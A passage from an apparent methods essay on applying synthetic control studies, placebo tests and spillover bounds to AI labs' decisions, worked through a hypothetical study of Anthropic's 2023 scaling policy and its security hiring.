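One way around this is to compare places instead of companies. The petition site Change.org added an AI writing tool. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from a country that had the tool to a synthetic control built from English-language petitions in Australia, India and New Zealand. With the tool, petitions became longer and used more varied words, but they did no better on the study's measures of success.

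Researchers could do something similar whenever a lab treats one market differently from another. For example, Claude 3 Opus reached users of Anthropic's web app in the EU 71 days later than in the United States, according to GovAI. Researchers could use that delay, with countries as the units, to help estimate the effects of access to the model. They would learn little about Anthropic's caution, because regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases in GovAI's data.

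If the unit has to be the company itself, it is best to study a single decision over a short window, because rivals then have less time to respond. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. An outcome that depends on having a very capable model might therefore be safe from imitation for a few months.

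Rivals can copy some outcomes much more easily than others. A rival can publish a safety policy within months, as OpenAI did, and advertise a job in a day, but building a security team takes longer. If rivals were the donors, the number of security staff would therefore be a better measure than the number of job openings. Outsiders can usually see only the openings, which is one reason to use donors from outside AI.

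### A study of the 2023 scaling policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy called for tighter protection against model theft as the company's models became more capable. A researcher could ask whether the policy led Anthropic to look for more security staff than it otherwise would have.

| Part of the study | Choice |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Anthropic publishes the policy on September 19, 2023 |
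| Outcome | Security jobs as a share of all jobs the company advertises |
| Donors | About fifteen business software companies, such as MongoDB, Atlassian and HubSpot |
| Early record | Monthly, January 2022 to August 2023 |
| Later record | Monthly, October 2023 to March 2024 |

The researcher would rebuild the monthly shares from archived copies of the companies' careers pages and leave out firms that mainly sell security products. The early record has 20 dates, more than either public safety index has. But Anthropic probably began hiring for the policy before publishing it, so a careful researcher would end the early record a few months sooner.

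These donors are probably untouched, because MongoDB, for example, had no obvious reason to change its security hiring when a young AI company published a safety document. OpenAI published a similar policy in December, but that doesn't matter because OpenAI isn't a donor.

The same donors would be much worse for a study of the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* for that model (April 7, 2026) reported a "striking leap" on many tests. A model that is very good at breaking into software gives every software company a reason to hire security staff, so the blend's share would rise too and the researcher would underestimate the effect on Anthropic.

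For the 2023 policy, the comparison would most likely fail because of a shock to Anthropic itself. On September 25, six days after the policy came out, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. None of the software companies received a comparable investment, and monthly data can't separate the investment's effects from the policy's.

Suppose security makes up 13% of Anthropic's advertised jobs after the policy and the blend predicts 8%, so the researcher reports an effect of 5 points. If Amazon's money and its demands as a partner would have raised the share to 11% without the policy, the policy added 2 points. If the money mostly paid for sales staff and would have cut the share to 5%, the policy added 8 points.

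OpenAI offers a partial check. Microsoft announced a large new investment in it in January 2023, so the researcher could build a software blend for OpenAI and see whether OpenAI's security share changed over the next six months. If it hardly moved, there would be less reason to worry that Amazon's investment explains the gap at Anthropic. But this is only one case, and OpenAI was already better known and selling a very popular product.

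Small numbers are another problem. If Anthropic had 50 openings, each would count for 2 percentage points, and two or three advertisements would account for the whole 5-point effect.

### Publishing the weights first

The results of the 2023 policy are already on record, so researchers can no longer publish the weights before anyone can know the outcome. Abadie notes that for a future decision, researchers can publish them even before the treatment takes place.

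For Anthropic, the treatment could be the next revision of the scaling policy that adds or drops a commitment on security. The researcher would start saving the same careers pages every month and publish the donor list, the job categories, the weights and a rule for deciding which revisions count. The plan could let the researcher update the weights regularly as new data come in, but only before the revision. Six months after the revision, the researcher would report the gap, whatever it was.

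If the revision took two years to arrive, the researcher would have 24 monthly figures collected in the same way. The plan could also specify in advance when to drop a donor, for instance if it starts training frontier models or becomes one of Anthropic's large customers.

None of this removes the contamination from a donor. Anthropic could also read the plan, and if its managers wanted to look good, they could easily relabel some engineering jobs as security jobs. The researcher would therefore need to classify jobs by the work they describe, using rules fixed in advance.

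Publishing the weights early also exposes a bad blend before anyone relies on it. If the blend misses Anthropic's security share by 6 points in months without a policy change, a 5-point gap after a revision is little evidence that the revision had an effect.

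## What placebo tests and bounds can say with a handful of labs

Anthropic's own quiet months are one guide to how large a gap between Anthropic and the blend can appear when nothing has happened. Economists usually look for another with a placebo test, which computes the same gap for units that never received the treatment. They need such guides because they can't calculate an ordinary margin of error from a single treated unit.

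### Ranking the treated lab among its donors

In the standard version, which Abadie describes, the researcher does the following:

1. Build a blend for the treated unit and record how far it misses that unit before and after the treatment.
2. Pretend that one of the donors received the treatment on the same date, build a blend for it from the other units, and record the misses.
3. Do the same for every other donor.
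4. See where the treated unit ranks.

Some donors are hard to match even in quiet years, and their later gaps will be large for that reason alone. The researcher therefore ranks the units by a ratio:

r = (typical miss after the treatment) / (typical miss before it)

The typical miss is the square root of the average squared gap. With J donors, the p-value is

p = (number of units, counting the treated one, whose r is at least as large as the treated unit's) / (J + 1)

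Suppose a lab has a ratio of 6 and its five donors have ratios of 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 2.5 and 3. Only one of the six, the lab itself, has a ratio of at least 6, so p is 1/6, or 0.167. A ratio of 600 would give the same p-value. Because the count always includes the treated lab, p can never fall below 1/(J + 1), where J is the number of donors. Reaching the customary threshold of 0.05 therefore requires at least nineteen donors.

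| Study | Donors | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as donors for Anthropic | 3 | 0.25 |
| Five donors | 5 | 0.167 |
| Security hiring, with software companies as donors | 15 | 0.063 |
| German reunification | 16 | 0.059 |
| Nineteen donors | 19 | 0.05 |
| California's tobacco programme | 38 | 0.026 |

Even the German study can't produce a p-value as low as 0.05, however large the effect of reunification was. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) reports that California ranked first of 39, so its p-value is the lowest possible, 1/39.

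Lei and Sudijono tried to make placebo tests more informative for small groups by comparing the treated unit with two donors at a time. For every pair of donors, they build blends for the treated unit and for both members of the pair, using only the remaining donors. The p-value is the share of pairs for which the treated unit does not have the largest ratio of the three. Five donors make ten pairs, so the p-value can now be as low as 0 or 0.1.

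The finer scale doesn't strengthen the guarantee. With six companies and a threshold of 0.05, Lei and Sudijono's proof guarantees only that the chance of a false alarm is at most one in six. The actual rate was usually much lower in simulations, but those used groups of 30 American states, far more than six companies. With three donors the method hardly makes sense, because setting two aside leaves only one company in each "blend".

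### Borrowing placebos from earlier dates

A researcher with few donors can also run placebo tests with false treatment dates. In *Short-Run Multi-Outcome Effects of Nightlife Regulation in San Juan*, Arroyo (2025) studied a 2023 ordinance that restricted late-night alcohol sales in the city. Screening cut 77 possible donor municipalities to six, so the p-value could not fall below 1/7, or 0.143. Arroyo then added seven placebos by pretending that the ordinance had taken effect in earlier quarters, which made 14 cases and lowered the minimum p-value to 1/14, or 0.071.

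The test returned 0.071, the lowest value it could give, which is still above 0.05. A different test compared only the first quarter after the ordinance with the 19 quarters before it and returned 0.6. The new rules were in force for only seven weeks of that quarter, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Arroyo therefore puts more weight on the sizes of the estimates. Jobs in hotels and restaurants rose by about 68 per 1,000 residents relative to the blend, while violent crime and late-night disorder hardly changed. This is a sensible way to report a small study, but the size of an estimate doesn't show what caused the change. The ordinance exempted registered hotel guests, which might have moved business to hotels, and strong tourism could have produced similar figures.

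A placebo test that uses false dates needs many earlier periods for comparison. If a researcher ranks the gap after the Mythos decision against the gaps in the three earlier editions of the safety index, it will be the largest of the four about one time in four by chance. With 20 earlier months, the study of security hiring could reach a p-value as low as 1/21, or 0.048, but dropping three of those months because Anthropic began hiring early would raise that minimum to 1/18, or 0.056. Neighbouring months also tend to resemble each other, so 20 months contain less information than 20 independent observations.

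### When the ratio breaks down

If the treatment is Anthropic's founding, there are no earlier misses, so the ratio of later to earlier misses can't be calculated. If the record before treatment is very short, the ratio can be misleading. A blend that missed a lab by 0.01 points on two early dates and by 0.5 afterwards has a ratio of 50. A donor whose blend missed by 0.5 and then by 2 has a ratio of only 4, although its later gap is four times as large.

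This can go badly wrong with the safety index. Suppose a researcher studies the Mythos decision using only the overall scores of the eight companies in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. Six of them had winter scores between those of other companies, so some blend matches each of them perfectly, and the ratio of the summer gap to the winter gap is infinite. Alibaba had the lowest winter score. Its closest match, DeepSeek, was 0.04 points away in winter and 0.40 in summer, a ratio of 10. Anthropic had the highest winter score, and its gap from OpenAI went from 0.36 to 0.38, a ratio of about 1.06, the smallest of the eight.

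Anthropic ranks last, with a p-value of 1. It would have ranked last even if its lead over OpenAI had tripled, because every other company's ratio would still have been larger.

Abadie mentions an alternative that avoids the division. The researcher discards donors whose blends fitted much worse before treatment than the treated unit's did, then compares the later gaps directly. But each discarded donor raises the lowest possible p-value, which is 0.167 with five donors and 0.25 with three.

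### Placebos that the treatment has reached

The donors in a placebo test are supposed to show what happens without the treatment. In the earlier invented case, a treatment raises a lab's share of safety staff by 3 points and those of donors A, B and C by 2, 1 and 0. This contamination has already reduced the lab's measured gap to 1.7 points. The example assumes that all the blends fitted equally well before the treatment, so the researcher can compare later gaps directly. Each placebo blend weights its companies equally.

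| | True change | Placebo gap, lab left out of the blends | Placebo gap, lab included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Donor B | 1 | 0 | −0.67 |
| Donor C | 0 | −1.5 | −2 |

Without spillovers, and with the lab left out of the blends, all three placebo gaps would be zero and the lab's would be 3. With spillovers, donor C can have a larger gap than the lab, even though C is the one company that didn't change. The researcher can partly fix this by counting only gaps in the same direction as the lab's. Abadie notes that a treated unit inside a placebo blend tends to push the placebo gap the opposite way, so a one-sided test can be better at detecting an effect. In this example, the one-sided test would again rank the lab's gap first.

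Using only clean donors as placebos avoids the distortion, if there are enough of them. In Cao and Dowd's simulations of this approach, the placebo test detected a true effect in 99% of runs when the clean donors closely resembled the treated unit, but detected the same effect in only 20% when they were very different.

Di Stefano and Mellace's method, which keeps the contaminated donors and subtracts their estimated spillovers, had the opposite problem. With very different clean donors, its test reported an effect in 58% of runs where there was none, instead of the intended 5%. Cao and Dowd's own test compares the later gap with gaps at earlier dates instead of with other units. It kept false alarms near 5% and still found the effect in 92% of runs, though it used 50 dates.

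### Which rival would get the safety motive

The pretend treatment is also hard to define. Abadie asks of his own German example, "France would reunify with whom?" For the replacement question, we would have to say which rival is assigned a safety motive and what that would change. OpenAI and Google DeepMind arguably had some of that motive already, and Meta would be a very different company if it had been founded out of concern for AI risk.

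Decisions make better placebos. Any developer could have published a scaling policy in September 2023, so it is easy to imagine Meta publishing one. The decision to restrict Mythos works less well as a placebo, because a developer without such a model had nothing to restrict.

A placebo test's p-value is a true false-alarm rate only if every unit was equally likely to receive the treatment. Lei and Sudijono think that is plausible for an event such as an earthquake within a small region, but Anthropic's founders chose its purpose. Suppose that, among six companies, Anthropic had a 50% chance of being the one with a safety motive, and that it would have had the largest ratio with or without that motive. The treated company would then rank first at least half the time even if the motive had no effect, so the correct p-value would be 0.5, not 0.167.

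Researchers can check how unequal the chances of treatment could be before a result stops being statistically significant. For California, Lei and Sudijono let each state's chance of treatment range from 1/1.4 to 1.4 times an equal share. Beyond roughly that range, the result might no longer be significant at the 0.05 level. Anthropic's and Meta's chances of becoming a safety-motivated lab surely differed by much more than that.

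Abadie replies that the test need not imitate random assignment. It shows how unusual the treated unit's gap is by comparing it with a benchmark that the researcher builds from the data. It doesn't estimate what another sample would have shown. In the original Basque study, the sample was every region of Spain, so there was no wider population to draw from.

On this reading, a placebo test can still be useful for AI labs. It might reveal that Anthropic's gap after a decision is three times as large as any donor's, which a chart of all the gaps would show better than a p-value of 0.167. But the ranking doesn't show what caused the gap, which could be Amazon's investment just as easily as the scaling policy.

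### How large a spillover would change the answer

Placebo tests don't measure spillovers, but a researcher can still ask how large the spillovers would have to be to matter. The reported gap equals the true effect minus the weighted average spillover, so the true effect is the gap plus that average. If the average lies between −c and +c, and the blend is otherwise right, the true effect lies within c of the gap. Its sign is known only if the absolute value of the gap is larger than c.

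| Weighted average spillover | True effect if the gap is 1 | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Positive |
| −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | Unknown |
| 0 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | Positive |
| −1.5 to 0 | −0.5 to 1 | Unknown |

Knowing the direction of the spillovers can help more than knowing their size. If the gap is 1 and we assume that rivals only ever copied Anthropic's safety hiring, the effect must have been positive, but if we assume that Anthropic drew safety staff away from its rivals, we can be sure of a positive effect only if they lost few staff this way.

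It is harder to tell whether the effect on the industry is positive or negative. Suppose the lab has two rivals of its own size, and its decision lowers each rival's share of safety staff by 0.5 points. If the estimated effect on the lab is 1 point, the true effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. But the changes at all three companies add up to 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the industry as a whole has lost safety staff. If both rivals lose the same amount, the effect on the lab is positive as long as each loses less than 1 point, but the effect on the industry is positive only if each loses less than a third of a point.

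O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee give a cruder bound that doesn't require the exact weights on each contaminated donor:

bias ≤ (number of donors) × (largest weight) × (largest spillover)

In the three-donor example, the largest weight is 0.5 and the largest spillover is 2, so the limit on the bias is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 points, although the actual bias is 1.3. One suggested approach when the spillover is unknown is to find how large it would have to be for the estimate to possibly change sign. For a gap of 1 with those weights, that threshold is about 0.67 points. When the weights are positive and sum to one, as in an ordinary synthetic control, the weighted average of the spillovers can't exceed the largest one, so the threshold rises to 1 point.

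Cao and Dowd apply the same idea to contaminated donors that a researcher has failed to list. Their corrected estimate for California in 1990 was a rise of 3.72 packs of cigarettes per person. A missed spillover of 17.07 packs in the most influential state could have produced all of it, as could 9.66 packs in each of two states. They estimated a spillover of 26.87 packs in Nevada that year, so one of 17 is quite believable and the 1990 result is fragile. The largest estimated fall, 18.96 packs eleven years after the tax, is much less fragile, because one missed state would need a spillover far larger than Nevada's to account for it.

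Nevada provided a figure for judging which values of c were reasonable. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much one AI developer's decision changed another's safety work, so a researcher would have to defend a value of c by argument alone.

The blend may also be wrong for reasons other than spillovers. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework for Causal Inference Under Interference* (2025) lets researchers vary the strength of interference and of unmeasured confounding together. In *Learning about Treatment Effects in Panels under Unknown Interference*, Wei (2026) uses the early record to limit the error from these other sources, assuming that every possible blend's later miss would have been at most some multiple of its typical earlier one. If that allows a miss of 0.6 points, then a gap of 1 with c at 0.5 gives a range from −0.1 to 2.1, so the effect could be positive or negative. The rule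 is less suitable for very short records, because it allows no such error for a blend that fits perfectly, even if the blend fits only because there were two dates to match.

Wei's method doesn't need a donor that the treatment left unaffected, but the data can't rule out an equal change everywhere, so the researcher has to assume a limit on how much the donors changed. Wei tried this on an Arizona law that made employers verify their workers' legal status. Earlier research had found that the law cut the targeted group's share of the state's population by 1.5 percentage points, but some of those people may have moved to the comparison states. Wei assumed that the total change across those states was at most twice the number of people in the group who would have lived in Arizona without the law. The resulting range included the 1.5-point fall, but also zero and increases. Halving the limit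 still didn't show whether the law raised or lowered the group's share.

A similar limit applies to one kind of spillover in AI safety hiring, the movement of researchers between labs. If 20 safety researchers left OpenAI for Anthropic after a decision by Anthropic, their departure reduced OpenAI's safety staff by at most 20. Copying has no such limit, because OpenAI could respond to the same decision by hiring five people or five hundred.
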